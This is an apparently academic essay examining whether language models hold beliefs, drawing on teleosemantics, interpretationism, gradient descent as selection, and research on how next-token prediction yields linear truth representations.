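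If she is right, anyone who attributes beliefs to a language model must hold a theory of belief without any norm. Her claim is much stronger than that of Hofweber and his colleagues, who accept a truth norm and still leave room for language models to have beliefs. They also give a different reason why base models lack beliefs. They think it is because of what the training is for, which fine-tuning can change. But fine-tuning ordinarily changes only a network's parameters, so if the network's structure is the obstacle, neither fine-tuning for truthfulness nor training on better books can remove it.

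The truth standard doesn't mention structure, so a structural argument has to depend on some feature of the network that stops its false states from being incorrect. One candidate is that a network might be unable to apply the concept of belief to itself, since Shah holds that anyone who deliberates about what to believe must have that concept. But infants and dogs presumably lack the concept too, and most people credit them with beliefs. Shah's requirement concerns deliberation, and a creature can believe a great deal without deliberating.

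The AI and robotics researcher Murray Shanahan is more concerned with whether a system has any contact with the world. In *Talking about Large Language Models*, he points out that we ordinarily apply the word "believe" to agents that move around in the same world as us, so we can check their beliefs against it. When we give a "bare-bones" model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and it continues with "Neil Armstrong", we have really asked it which words are likely to come next, given the text that people have written. Shanahan thinks such a model does not truly have beliefs, but that the concept of belief fits better as developers build the model into a larger system, especially one that uses tools, takes in images or controls a robot.

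Shanahan and Hofweber's group can agree about the camera, but they seem to disagree about models trained only on reliable books. Suppose a publisher in 1982 had trained a model only on medical textbooks that specialists had checked line by line. Because the publisher chose the text for its truth, the model's states might have the function of being true, and its wrong answer about ulcers would then express a false belief. By Shanahan's test, it is hard to see how the model could have any beliefs about ulcers, because it has no access to a stomach.

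Shanahan's test, which requires a believer to be able to check claims against the world, makes more sense applied to the believer as a whole than to each belief. A schoolchild who read in a textbook that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon can't check it, but she certainly believes it. She passes the test because she can find out that she is wrong about other things, such as where her shoes are or whether it's raining, and has done so for years. It is harder to say how much of this ability a model needs, and whether a web search counts when it returns only more text.

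### Truth as a means to something else

Levinstein and Herrmann (2025), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, think that the arguments against belief in language models rest on a philosophical mistake. A system whose goal isn't truth may still have to track the truth to reach its goal, and they think we should expect this in many contexts. For example, Ramsey's man with the umbrella only wants to stay dry, but he has to be right about the rain to do that.

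The same could hold for predicting text. People who write "417 + 286 =" mostly go on to write "703". There are far too many sums for a network to memorise them all, so it will predict the text best if it has some way of working out the right answer. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein note that developers train models first to reduce prediction errors and then to produce desirable output. Since tracking the truth is useful for this, they call it a "live hypothesis" that the models represent truth, which experiments would have to test.

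If the argument from the training objective worked, it would also show that people have no beliefs. Natural selection shaped human brains, and it favoured whatever helped people to leave descendants. If the standard for a state is whatever the process that shaped it favoured, then the states in our brains are correct when they help us to reproduce, whether or not they are true. People obviously do have beliefs, so the argument must go wrong somewhere, most likely in premise 3, which gives every internal state the goal of the process as a whole.

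Hearts exist because pumping blood helped our ancestors to reproduce, and a heart that pumps badly is defective even if its owner has many children. Similarly, a belief that there is a snake in the grass may have helped people to reproduce by being true, in which case it is defective when there is no snake. So what a training process favours overall can differ from what a particular state is for, and the argument treats the two as the same.

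Hofweber and his colleagues could answer that the two cases differ. People's beliefs were useful to them mostly because they were true, whereas a text predictor's states were useful because they fitted the text, including its false parts. A snake bites people who believe that it isn't there, even if everyone they know agrees with them. But a base model that reads a list of amazing facts predicts the text worse if its knowledge of the Wall leads it to predict the truth.

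That is a better argument than the original, but it no longer shows that a text predictor has no beliefs. It depends on why each state was useful, which can differ by subject. A state that works out sums may have been useful because it gets them right, while one that has picked up the legend of the Wall may have been useful because writers repeat the legend. Human beliefs don't fit the comparison perfectly either, since a readiness to believe that a predator is near may have been useful even when the belief was false.

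Levinstein and Herrmann's point doesn't show that language models have beliefs either. A model that works out sums correctly has states that track the truth about sums, but for someone who accepts the truth norm, those states must also have the function of getting sums right. Whether they do depends on a theory of function. Herrmann and Levinstein instead require a representation to be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model in what it does. A representation could meet all of these requirements without anyone having trained the model to be truthful.

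### Letting behaviour decide

Some philosophers reject the question about function. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), start from what they call "bibliotechnism", the view that a language model is a cultural technology like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people have written and has no attitudes of its own. This view has difficulty with cases where a model uses a new name for a new thing.

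For example, someone describes a stray cat to a chatbot and asks what to call her. The chatbot suggests "Brindlewick" and explains how often Brindlewick should see a vet. No author has ever used that word for that cat, so the chatbot can't have taken the connection from its training text. If the chatbot meant to name the cat, that intention explains why the name refers to her. One could instead say that the name refers to the cat because the person accepts it, but the chatbot had already used it for her before the person replied.

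Lederman and Mahowald point out that *interpretationism*, a view associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, would solve the problem. It holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. On this view, very simple creatures can have beliefs, whether or not they are conscious or intelligent. The purpose of a model's training matters only as evidence of how the model will behave, so the two companies' identical models either both have beliefs or both lack them.

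What an interpretationist should say about a base model is less clear. The model continues one list by saying that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and another, headed "Common myths about China", by saying that it isn't. Supposing that the model wants to continue each text as its author would, and has beliefs about what authors write, explains more than supposing that it changes its mind whenever it reads a new heading. An interpretationist may well credit a base model with beliefs about text, which would be false whenever it misjudged an author. Whether it also has a belief about the Wall depends on whether we can detect any opinion about the Wall across the various texts it produces.

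Eric Schwitzgebel also wants behaviour to decide, but he asks for a little more than behaviour. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, argues that facts about belief depend entirely on how someone actually or potentially behaves and on what they experience, together with the passing thoughts that connect the two. Deeper facts about how the mind or brain works don't come into it. For example, a person who believes that there is beer in the fridge will do the following:

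- go to the fridge when she wants a beer, and say "yes" if someone asks whether there is any;
- conclude, when she hears that Jennifer is in the kitchen, that there is beer within ten feet of Jennifer;
- feel surprised if she opens the fridge and finds none.

Schwitzgebel treats belief as matching a pattern that includes behaviour and experience, so an octopus or a space alien with a very different brain could believe the same thing as a person. He thinks language models may soon match the behavioural part, or may already do so. They presumably don't feel surprise, and he suggests the term "belief*" for a state that matches the pattern in everything except experience.

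The philosopher David Chalmers says that a system has a *quasi-belief* that p if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p. Someone who thinks that real belief requires consciousness, or a truth norm, can still agree that a chatbot has a quasi-belief that the Wall is not visible from the Moon, and ask how stable that quasi-belief is.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a position between Chalmers's caution and confidence that language models have beliefs. It argues that our everyday practice of explaining what others do gives us some reason to attribute knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models, as long as we don't build too much into those words. Other evidence could defeat that reason. The paper recommends much more caution about consciousness. It also argues that attempts to explain away a model's apparent beliefs by describing how it came to produce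 its answers weaken the case for a mind like ours but don't rule out beliefs.

### What there would be left to disagree about

If behaviour determines whether a model has beliefs, the dispute shifts from the purpose of pretraining to which interpretation of the model's behaviour is best. Wilder points out in *Do LLMs Have Beliefs* that we can make sense of any behaviour if we suppose strange enough beliefs. A chatbot that recommends drinking bleach might believe that bleach is healthy, or believe that it isn't and want to hurt someone. Decision theorists have proved that an agent with sufficiently coherent preferences acts as if it were maximising its expected benefit according to some set of probabilities, which we may call its beliefs. But real systems are never that coherent, so Wilder thinks we have to compare them with what a rational agent ought to believe in the circumstances. This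 brings back a norm, but it guides the person interpreting the model, so nobody has to show that training gave any of the model's states a function.

The comparison can also rule beliefs out. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (2026) sets conditions under which a model's reported probabilities can't be the beliefs of any rational agent, whatever that agent wants. The probabilities and the decisions come from separate conversations, so that the first answer can't influence the second.

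A simple case shows how this is possible without knowing what the agent wants. Suppose a model has to decide whether to treat patients who may have an infection. Let p be the probability of infection, a the benefit of treating someone who has it, and b the benefit (probably negative) of treating someone who doesn't. The expected benefit of treatment is:

a·p + b·(1 − p)

For fixed a and b, this is a straight line in p, so it can change sign only once. Suppose a model treats patients when it reports a probability of 20% or 90%, but refuses when it reports 50%. Unless it values the outcomes differently from one patient to the next, either the numbers aren't its beliefs or it isn't rational.

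What a model tells us about its own reasons may be a poor guide as well. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, found that models choose as if they prioritized certain features of the options, in a way that varies with the case and is partly random, but have only limited ability to say which features drive their decisions. They call this "superficial belief". People are often bad at explaining their choices too, so this doesn't show that models lack beliefs, but it does mean we can't simply ask them for their reasons.

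The alternative is to look inside the model. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that methods which match internal features to beliefs and desires are too fragile to settle anything without behavioural evidence. That seems right for an interpretationist, but someone who accepts the truth norm has to consider more than behaviour, since two models that behave identically might still differ in whether their states have the function of being true.

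Suppose the model of 1982 blames stress for ulcers, both in magazine articles and in conversation, and recommends rest to every patient who asks. An interpretationist can say that it falsely believes that stress causes ulcers. But she hasn't yet said whether the falsehood is a fault in the model's state or only bad luck for the patients.

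## How training could give an internal state the job of being true

If the model of 1982 tells every ulcer patient to rest, it gives them bad advice. Whether one of its internal states has also failed depends on that state's function, and it isn't obvious how a pattern of numbers in a network could have one. *Teleosemantics* is a family of theories that answer the same question about animals. On these theories, what a state represents depends on the function it acquired through selection or learning, and a state can be wrong because it can fail to perform that function. If training is enough like selection, it could give functions to a language model's states too.

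### Functions that come from history

Hearts pump blood, and they also thump. The thumping helps doctors, but nobody thinks that it is what hearts are for. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, two philosophers who built theories of representation on biology, explain the difference by looking at the past. Hearts exist because pumping blood helped our ancestors to reproduce, and the noise played no part in that. Philosophers call pumping the heart's *selected effect*, and the general idea is:

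T has the function of doing F if and only if T exists now because earlier instances of T did F and, as a result, survived or left copies.

A diseased heart, then, still has its function, as a stopped clock does. Something can even have a function that its kind hardly ever performs. Millikan's example is sperm, whose function is to fertilise an egg, although nearly all of them die without doing so. So a belief could have the job of being true even in someone whose beliefs were mostly false.

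Millière and Buckner think that a state can be in error only if it has a function, and they illustrate this with a frog. A certain state in the frog's brain occurs when a fly passes, and sometimes when a bee does. If frogs have this state because it helped their ancestors catch flies, then its function is to occur when a fly passes, and it is in error when a bee sets it off.

Philosophers who agree on this much still disagree about what such a state represents. Suppose a toad snaps at a speck of dirt. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Neander holds that the toad's state has the function of responding to small, dark, moving things, because toads that responded to them caught more flies. On her view, the toad has seen the speck correctly and is merely unlucky not to get a meal.

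Millikan looks instead at what uses the state. She calls whatever makes a signal its *producer* and whatever acts on it its *consumer*. When a honeybee finds nectar, it dances at the hive, and the other bees fly off in a direction and for a distance that match features of the dance. As Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Millikan thinks the dance represents something because it does its job by way of this match. In the past, the watching bees gained from following a dance only when there was nectar where it pointed, so a dance that points to an empty field is wrong. Likewise, snapping helped the toad's ancestors only when the moving thing was food, so the toad's state represents food and is wrong when the toad snaps at the speck of dirt.

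Fred Dretske wanted to include functions that come from learning. On an early version of his theory, which Goldstein and Levinstein describe in a note, a state represents that p if it carried the information that p at the end of the period in which the animal learned to use it. A toddler's parents might correct her until only dogs set off her "dog" state. On this account, if a fox sets it off a week later, she is mistaken. Critics objected that children's learning has no definite end. Had the fox come along a week earlier, the state might have ended up about dogs or foxes. A language model's training, by contrast, ordinarily stops at a definite moment.

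Nicholas Shea combines several of these ideas. He starts with an outcome that a system reliably produces in varied circumstances and that evolution, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised. On his view, the system's states represent the conditions that explain how it produced that outcome. A state can do this by correlating with a condition, as smoke does with fire, or by sharing a structure with something, as a map does with a town.

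### Being about something and having to be true

The toad's state represents food, and it is supposed to occur only when food is there. These features usually go together in a toad's eye, but some states have only the first. A hungry toad may have a state that represents food and makes it go looking, and nothing is wrong with that state even if the pond has no food. Millikan calls such states directive, because their job is to get the animal to make the world match them, whereas a descriptive state's job is to match the world. The bee's dance is both, because it shows other bees where the nectar is and sends them there.

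When a woman imagines her sofa against the other wall, her mental state is about the sofa, and its job is presumably to help her try out the arrangement before she moves anything. It does that job well even while the sofa stays where it is. So a function can settle what a state is about without giving it the job of being true, and only a function that gives it that job can make it a belief.

This limits what some well-known arguments about language models can establish. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the numbers inside a model that has only processed text are about dogs, uranium or rainstorms, or only about patterns in language. They argue that some states of language models are *referentially grounded*, meaning that they refer to things in the world. They add that a system can have such states without having a mind or understanding language. In the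 first version they circulated (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023), they said they weren't claiming that the models have any conception of truth or falsity. A state could be about Paris without aiming at truth, as a screenplay can.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, draw a similar line. They offer a function-based theory of how an AI system's output can attribute a property to something, and they treat whether the system is committed to that attribution as a further question.

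So a state in a model is truth-directed only if training preserved it, or the mechanism that produces it, because the state matched how things are.

### Whether gradient descent selects anything

At each step of pretraining, the training program measures how badly the network predicted the next token. This measure is the *loss*, and for a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. If "Paris" comes next, a network that gave it a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69, and one that gave it 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11. The program then works out, for each parameter w, how the loss L would change if w changed slightly, and moves w a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

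new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. This procedure is *gradient descent*.

On the face of it, gradient descent is unlike natural selection. Natural selection needs a population whose members differ, and some of them must leave more offspring than others. Gradient descent repeatedly changes a single network, which has no rivals or offspring, and the changes aren't random.

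Goldstein and Levinstein nonetheless describe training as a form of artificial selection. Arrangements of weights that reduce prediction error tend to last, just as traits that help an animal tend to persist, so they think an arrangement's function depends on its role in reducing the loss. To the objection that mutations are random while changes to weights are not, they reply that the difference doesn't matter, because in both cases an optimisation process gives a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. This reply treats the two cases as alike a little too quickly, because natural selection doesn't literally have goals, and the selected-effect theory was attractive precisely because it explained purposes without assuming any.

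A better reply is that learning in animals has no rivals or offspring either. When a rat learns to press a lever for food, its brain strengthens some connections and lets others weaken, and most teleosemanticists accept that this can give the connections a function. Justin Garson, a philosopher of biology, counts things that persist without being copied, such as connections between nerve cells, provided that some last longer than others because of what they do. The definition of a selected effect turns on the word "because", and gradient descent meets that condition. For a small step, the change in the loss is approximately the sum, over all the parameters, of each parameter's change times its effect on the loss:

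ΔL ≈ Σ (∂L/∂w) × Δw = −η × Σ (∂L/∂w)²

No term in this sum can increase the loss. Each parameter moved only in the direction that improved the prediction, so it has its final value partly because of its effect on the prediction. This is a bit like tuning a guitar, where the peg ends up in its position because the string sounds right there, without anyone selecting the best string from many variants.

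Training doesn't give a function to everything in the network. The parameters start from random values, and some traces of these may survive. A training step that improves predictions on one batch of text can worsen them on the next. Some features may also be by-products, like the thumping of the heart. So to establish that a particular feature has a function, we would have to show that it lasted because of what it did. Researchers are better placed to do this than biologists, since they can save the network at many stages of training, remove the feature and see whether the predictions get worse.

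A model's beliefs, if it has any, would probably be activations, but training adjusts only the parameters. Millikan's account of *derived* functions answers this kind of difficulty. A chameleon's skin has a mechanism whose function is to match whatever the chameleon is sitting on. If the chameleon sits on a tablecloth that no chameleon has ever seen, the pattern on its skin still has the function of matching that tablecloth, which it derives from the mechanism. Likewise, if training gives some mechanism in a network the function of producing states that match how things are, a state it produces for a completely new sentence has the derived function of matching whatever that sentence is about.

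### Copies and accidents

A theory on which functions depend on history has trouble with exact duplicates, much as Velleman's account had trouble with a world that sprang into existence fifteen years ago. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning reduces his body to its elements in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into a physical replica of him. The replica greets his friends and goes home to write philosophy. Davidson thought that this "Swampman" couldn't recognise the friends, since it had never met them, and that it had no thoughts at all. Teleosemantics seems to have the same result. No process selected anything in Swampman's brain, so its states would have no functions, and it wouldn't believe that it's raining even when it said so and picked up an umbrella.

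Similarly, suppose that by a nearly impossible coincidence, a random number generator produced the exact weights of the vintage model. This accidental model would give the same answers as the trained one, but none of its states would be right or wrong about anything.

A company that runs a chatbot for millions of people runs many copies of one file of weights, and each copy exists because the original worked. Functions normally pass from one generation to the next by copying, so the copies have the same functions as the original, even if someone stole them.

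Teleosemanticists usually accept the conclusion about Swampman and argue that it is less damaging than it seems. Millikan says that she is describing what beliefs actually are, as chemists describe what water is, so her account doesn't have to fit every imaginable case. Neander makes a similar point with a cow. If lightning made an exact replica of a cow, most people would call it a cow, but biologists classify animals by descent, and nobody thinks that the replica refutes them. Another reply is that functions can appear quickly. Swampman would start learning from his first mistakes, and on Shea's view the states that this learning stabilised could soon represent things.

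The accidental model can't learn in this way if its weights are fixed. If a company tested the file and kept it because it answered well, this would give a function to the file as a whole, but it is hard to say whether that function would extend to any state inside it.

A theory based on training history gives a more sensible result in one respect than one based on what developers intended. If functions come from what the training rewarded, the two companies' identical models have the same functions, even though the companies had different reasons for training them on the same reference books.

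### One history, two functions

Suppose that a base model has a state S that becomes active when it reads about the capital of France, and that S makes the word "Paris" more probable. It is tempting to label S "Paris is the capital of France". Here are two functions that it might have:

- **City function:** S is supposed to be active only if Paris is the capital of France.
- **Text function:** S is supposed to be active only if the text would go on as though Paris were the capital of France.

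Say that S was active for 1,000 passages during training. In 990 of them the next word was "Paris". The other ten came from a novel in which the government has moved to Lyon, and from some careless school essays. Both functions can explain everything that happened:

| | If S has the city function | If S has the text function |
|---|---|---|
| The 990 passages | S was right about France, and most writers know the capital, so S helped with the prediction | S was right about how the passage went on, so it helped with the prediction |
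| The other ten | S was right about France, but the writer was inventing or mistaken, so training weakened S a little | S was wrong about how the passage went on, so training corrected it |
| Why S survived | Paris is the capital, and writers usually say so | Writers usually write "Paris" |

The adjustments to the parameters depended only on the words the network read and the word that came next. The adjustments would have been the same whichever function S had, so nobody could find out which it was by reading the training records.

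The same problem arises with frogs, whose internal state could be about flies or about small moving shadows on the retina, since the two came together throughout their ancestors' history. Philosophers call this the indeterminacy of function, and one way to reduce it is to change one thing while holding the other fixed. If a lead pellet casts the same shadow as a fly, the frog that swallows it goes hungry, so the state was useful because of the fly and not the shadow alone.

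Suppose France had moved its capital to Lyon in 1900, but every writer had kept writing "Paris". Training would have gone exactly as it did, and S would have been just as useful. But if Paris had remained the capital and every writer had written "Lyon", S would never have formed. This suggests that S has the text function.

Someone who favours the city function can reply that the test gives the wrong result for the frog. If we hold fixed the nutrients that reach the frog's stomach, it makes no difference to the frog whether they came from a fly, yet nobody concludes that the frog's state is about the contents of its stomach. Writers' words are just the route by which facts about France reach the network, and writers wouldn't have written "Paris" so often if it weren't the capital. This reply is fair for Paris but much less convincing for the Great Wall, since many writers get the facts about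 it wrong.

S probably comes from a mechanism that handles many subjects, so looking at how training shaped that mechanism where the facts and the texts disagreed could also help us decide between the functions. If the mechanism learned to reproduce writers' mistakes, that favours the text function. If it kept representing the facts while another part of the network adjusted the output for novels and lists of amazing facts, that favours the city function.

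S's function also depends on what uses it. In a base model, S may only affect the next word. But suppose developers train the model further to book train tickets, and the training program rewards bookings that get customers where they want to go. If the model uses S to work out where a customer who asks for "the French capital" wants to go, the processes that use S succeed only if Paris really is the capital. By Millikan's reasoning, S is then supposed to match the actual capital.

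Millière and Buckner describe a useful test for misrepresentation, but it can't settle this by itself. If a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, researchers can check whether its activations represent the subject as plural, change them to represent it as singular, and see whether the verb changes too. If it does, the error probably came from a mistaken state. But Millière and Buckner say that a theory of representation must first supply the standard of correctness. When S is active during the novel about Lyon, a researcher who switches it off may get the model to write "Lyon". This corrects a mistake about the novel if S has the text function, but removes a truth about France if S has the city function.

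S might also have neither function. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a model's states may be partly or wholly "alien", because the model could track features that help it predict but don't correspond to any human concept.

### What human feedback could add

Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that next-token prediction is a task about words and so can't give a model's states functions that involve the world. (Grindrod reports that Butlin has since modified his position.) Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a state can be about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and a process such as evolution or training preserved it because it carried that information. They think language models easily meet the first condition, because people who live in the world write the text, so the text carries information about the world. The connection is indirect, but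 people too know about quarks and ancient cities only through long chains of books and instruments.

They argue tentatively that pretraining is sometimes enough to meet the second condition. Their best examples are models trained only on the moves of a board game. Goldstein and Levinstein describe one that learned Othello from lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without any rules or pictures. Researchers could tell from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they edited the activations, the model's next move changed. Training seems to have preserved these states because they matched the board.

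Othello is an unusually favourable case, though. The moves in a game record completely determine the position, so a record can't contain a popular myth about where the discs are. The internal state that matches the board is therefore almost always the one that best predicts the text. Writing about China or ulcers does contain popular myths, so a false state can sometimes predict it better than a true one.

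Coelho Mollo and Millière's most straightforward argument is about fine-tuning, in which developers train chatbots further to meet norms such as factual accuracy. Whether an answer is accurate depends on how the world is, and states that help the model give true answers survive this training because they carry information about the world. The 2023 version of the paper also relied on *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. They don't mention this argument in their summary of the final version, which appeared in 2026. It was weaker, since a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters and it isn't clear what a prompt could select.

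The argument from fine-tuning depends on who judges the accuracy. Cappelen and Dever invent a program called SmartCredit, which gives a woman named Lucie a credit score of 550. The bank tells her the number represents how creditworthy she is. But the programmers trained SmartCredit on millions of old cases and rewarded it for matching the score a human assessor had given. If the assessors had been prejudiced against people from Lucie's neighbourhood, the training would have rewarded SmartCredit for reproducing the prejudice. So it is at least as plausible that the number has the job of matching the score an assessor would have given.

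The same applies to human raters, who, as Hofweber and his colleagues concede, may connect a model only to their own beliefs. This is less of a problem when a rater looks up the answer, and even less of one when a program runs the code or checks the sum. Developers can also say that they hired the raters to get true answers, and that their intentions give the model a function, just as the intentions of a thermometer's makers give the thermometer one. But those intentions concern the chatbot's answers, and the developers probably never thought about S.

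Coelho Mollo and Millière also deny that a camera can give a model truth-directed states just by connecting it to the world. Without the right learning history, a model that takes in images may represent only patterns of pixels. The two are more hopeful about recent robots whose training combines images, language, the positions of their joints, and actions. If the training rewards a robot for picking up a cup, the frog's test gives a clear result, because a photograph can produce the same pixels as a cup but gives the robot no cup to pick up.

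Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, accepts that referential grounding is what matters but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

### The job of a sentence

Grindrod doubts that training gives a model's internal states functions of the right kind. He imagines a sophisticated artificial language in which no word refers to anything. A language model could presumably learn to predict texts in it very well, so success at prediction doesn't require any connection with the world. He also finds it odd that fine-tuning would make the difference. Fine-tuning is a fairly small addition to pretraining, and GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, beat earlier fine-tuned models on many tasks without any fine-tuning.

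Neither argument is decisive. The artificial language shows that a model can predict some texts without representing the world, but many regularities in English exist because of the world, and a model might predict English better by representing it. As for fine-tuning, a function doesn't depend on how much training produced it or how impressive the results were. A few lessons can turn a dog's habit of barking at strangers into an alarm for its owner. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves point out that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what models can do since the first version of their paper.

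Grindrod looks instead at the functions of words rather than of internal states. According to Millikan, people keep using a form of words because it has an effect that serves both speakers and hearers, which she calls its *stabilizing function*. People keep using sentences that state things, such as "Paris is the capital of France", because these give hearers true beliefs often enough for hearers to keep listening and speakers to keep talking. A particular sentence has this function because of where its words come from, whatever is going on in the speaker's mind. An ant that happens to trace the sentence in the sand hasn't said anything, because the words' function had nothing to do with its path. But a language model produces the sentence because it has learned how people use those words, and Grindrod concludes that the model's sentence means what ours does.

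If Grindrod is right, a chatbot's statement that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon fails in its function, as false statements generally do. But that function belongs to the sentence and comes from centuries of people talking to one another. The chatbot could print a sentence that is supposed to be true without having any internal state that is supposed to be true, so his argument doesn't show that the chatbot has beliefs.

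Ruyant, another philosopher, proposed in 2026 that language models represent appropriate linguistic production, or roughly what it would be right to say. This suggests a third function for S, which is to be active only when it would be appropriate to go on as though Paris were the capital. One advantage over the text function is that a spelling mistake in the training text can count as a mistake, even though the training program rewarded the network for predicting it. Another is that the proposal fits post-training, in which raters judge what a chatbot ought to have said.

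An appropriate continuation often has to be true, as in an encyclopedia or an answer to a tourist. In the novel about Lyon, however, it would be inappropriate to continue as though Paris were the capital. S would be defective if it were active there, even though Paris really is the capital, whereas a true belief is never incorrect.

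## What next-token prediction rewards

Pretraining rewards prediction, so it favours a state that separates true statements from false ones only if separating them helps the network predict what people wrote.

### Matching the frequencies of the text

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write the objective of pretraining, the *cross-entropy loss*, as:

L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)], with x drawn from p

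Here p is the frequency of each piece of text in the training data, p̂ is the probability the network gives it, and E is the average.

Suppose 100 training documents are identical up to the question "Can you see the Great Wall of China from the Moon?", after which 60 of them say "yes" and 40 say "no". If the network gives "yes" the probability q and "no" the rest, its average loss on the next word is:

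L(q) = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.6, where the loss is lowest, at 0.67. So the best predictor gives the myth a probability of 0.6. A network that had the facts right and gave "yes" a probability of 0.01 would have a loss of 2.77, and one that gave it a probability of 0.99 would have a loss of 1.85.

The same is true for any number of possible next tokens. If token i comes next a fraction pᵢ of the time, and the network gives it the probability qᵢ, then:

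−Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ + Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The first term on the right depends only on the text, so training can't change it. The second is never negative and is zero only when every qᵢ equals pᵢ. Training therefore pushes the network's probabilities toward the frequencies in the text, whether or not the text is true.

More text of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.6 more precise, but more context can lower the loss. Suppose 50 of the 100 documents are lists of amazing facts, 48 of which say "yes", and the other 50 are museum pages, 12 of which say "yes". A network that distinguishes the two kinds of document can give "yes" a probability of 0.96 in the lists and 0.24 on the museum pages, which cuts the average loss from 0.67 to 0.36. It can do this without representing anything about the Moon.

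Kalai and colleagues draw a related conclusion about *calibration*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 60% of the days for which she forecasts a 60% chance of rain. Suppose a network gives the texts above some probability threshold more total probability than their share of the training data. Scaling all those probabilities down a little would then reduce the loss. So a network won't have this mismatch if it is flexible enough to make that kind of adjustment and no small adjustment would reduce its loss. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, which fits this conclusion.

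A base model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 may therefore be perfectly calibrated to how often documents continue with "yes" and still be wrong about the Wall.

### When one false sentence predicts another

If three statements in a list are false, the next one is probably false too. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, call the general version of this idea the *Truth Co-occurrence Hypothesis*, the hypothesis that in ordinary text true statements tend to occur alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones. If so, a network that detects that a writer has called the Moon landing a hoax can raise the probability that the same writer will later say the Earth is flat.

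To find out how much a network could gain, they built a toy world with the following rules:

1. Each training example has four tokens, x, y, x′ and y′. The first and third are subjects, such as "the capital of France" and "Churchill's nationality". The second and fourth are attributes, such as "Paris" and "British".
2. Every subject has exactly one right attribute.
3. With probability ρ (the Greek letter rho), the example is true, and both attributes are the right ones.
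4. Otherwise the example is false, and a program picks each attribute at random from the whole set A of attributes.

The network has to predict y′ after reading the first three tokens. Suppose it has memorised every right attribute but ignores whether the first pair was true. Its best prediction then gives the right attribute probability ρ + (1 − ρ)/|A|, where |A| is the number of attributes, and each of the others probability (1 − ρ)/|A|.

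Now suppose it also compares y with the attribute it has memorised for x. If the example begins "the capital of France, Paris", then the example is almost certainly true, and the network can be nearly certain that "British" will follow "Churchill's nationality". If it begins "the capital of France, Rome", the example is false, and the network does best to spread its probability evenly over all the attributes. The network needs only one bit of information, "true example" or "false example". When there are many attributes, that bit reduces the average loss on y′ by:

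H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

| Share of true examples (ρ) | Saving on y′, in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | about 0.72 |
| 0.99 | about 0.08 |

The saving shrinks as false examples become rarer, because a network that assumes that everything is true is then seldom wrong.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small single-layer network on this kind of data, with 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99. Within about 1,000 batches of examples, the network had memorised the right attributes and predicted them with near certainty, even in false examples, where that prediction was nearly always wrong. Nothing else seemed to change until about batch 7,500, after around a million examples. Then a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations, could fairly suddenly tell true examples from false ones. At roughly the same time, the network lowered its probability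 for the right attribute in false examples. Because the probe was linear, its success means that the activations contained a *truth direction*, along which true and false statements separate. Other researchers have reported such directions in large models.

The mathematical version of the network shows how such a direction can arise. Attention adds the numbers for the subject to those for the attribute. Training arranges these numbers so that a subject and its right attribute partly cancel, while a mismatched pair such as "the capital of France" and "Rome" does not. The network then rescales the total to a standard length, as most transformers do. A matching pair has a smaller total, so rescaling makes the network's prediction for the next attribute stronger than it would be after a mismatch. The strength of the prediction therefore depends on whether the text matches what the network has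 memorised.

In this simplified version, the truth direction appeared even when every training example was true (ρ = 1), so it can't have lasted there because of any benefit from separating true examples from false ones. On the selected-effect theory it would be a by-product, like the thumping of the heart. When the researchers trained the whole network, including its attention, the direction still appeared at ρ = 0.999 but not at ρ = 1. This suggests that in this case it did depend on the reduction in loss from separating true examples from false ones.

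The hypothesis also has to be true of real text, and the evidence for that is thinner. Ravfogel and colleagues used a corpus of 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events according to whether they happened. About 2.1% of the confidently labelled events were "certainly false". If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be certainly false with probability 0.00044 (the square of 2.1%). The observed figure was 0.0009, about twice as high. Even so, if one event in an article was certainly false, another given event had roughly a 4% chance of being certainly false too. Moreover, the labels record how the article presents an event, so if an article correctly reports that a minister did not resign, the resignation counts as certainly false. The figures may therefore show mainly that denials cluster, rather than that false claims do.

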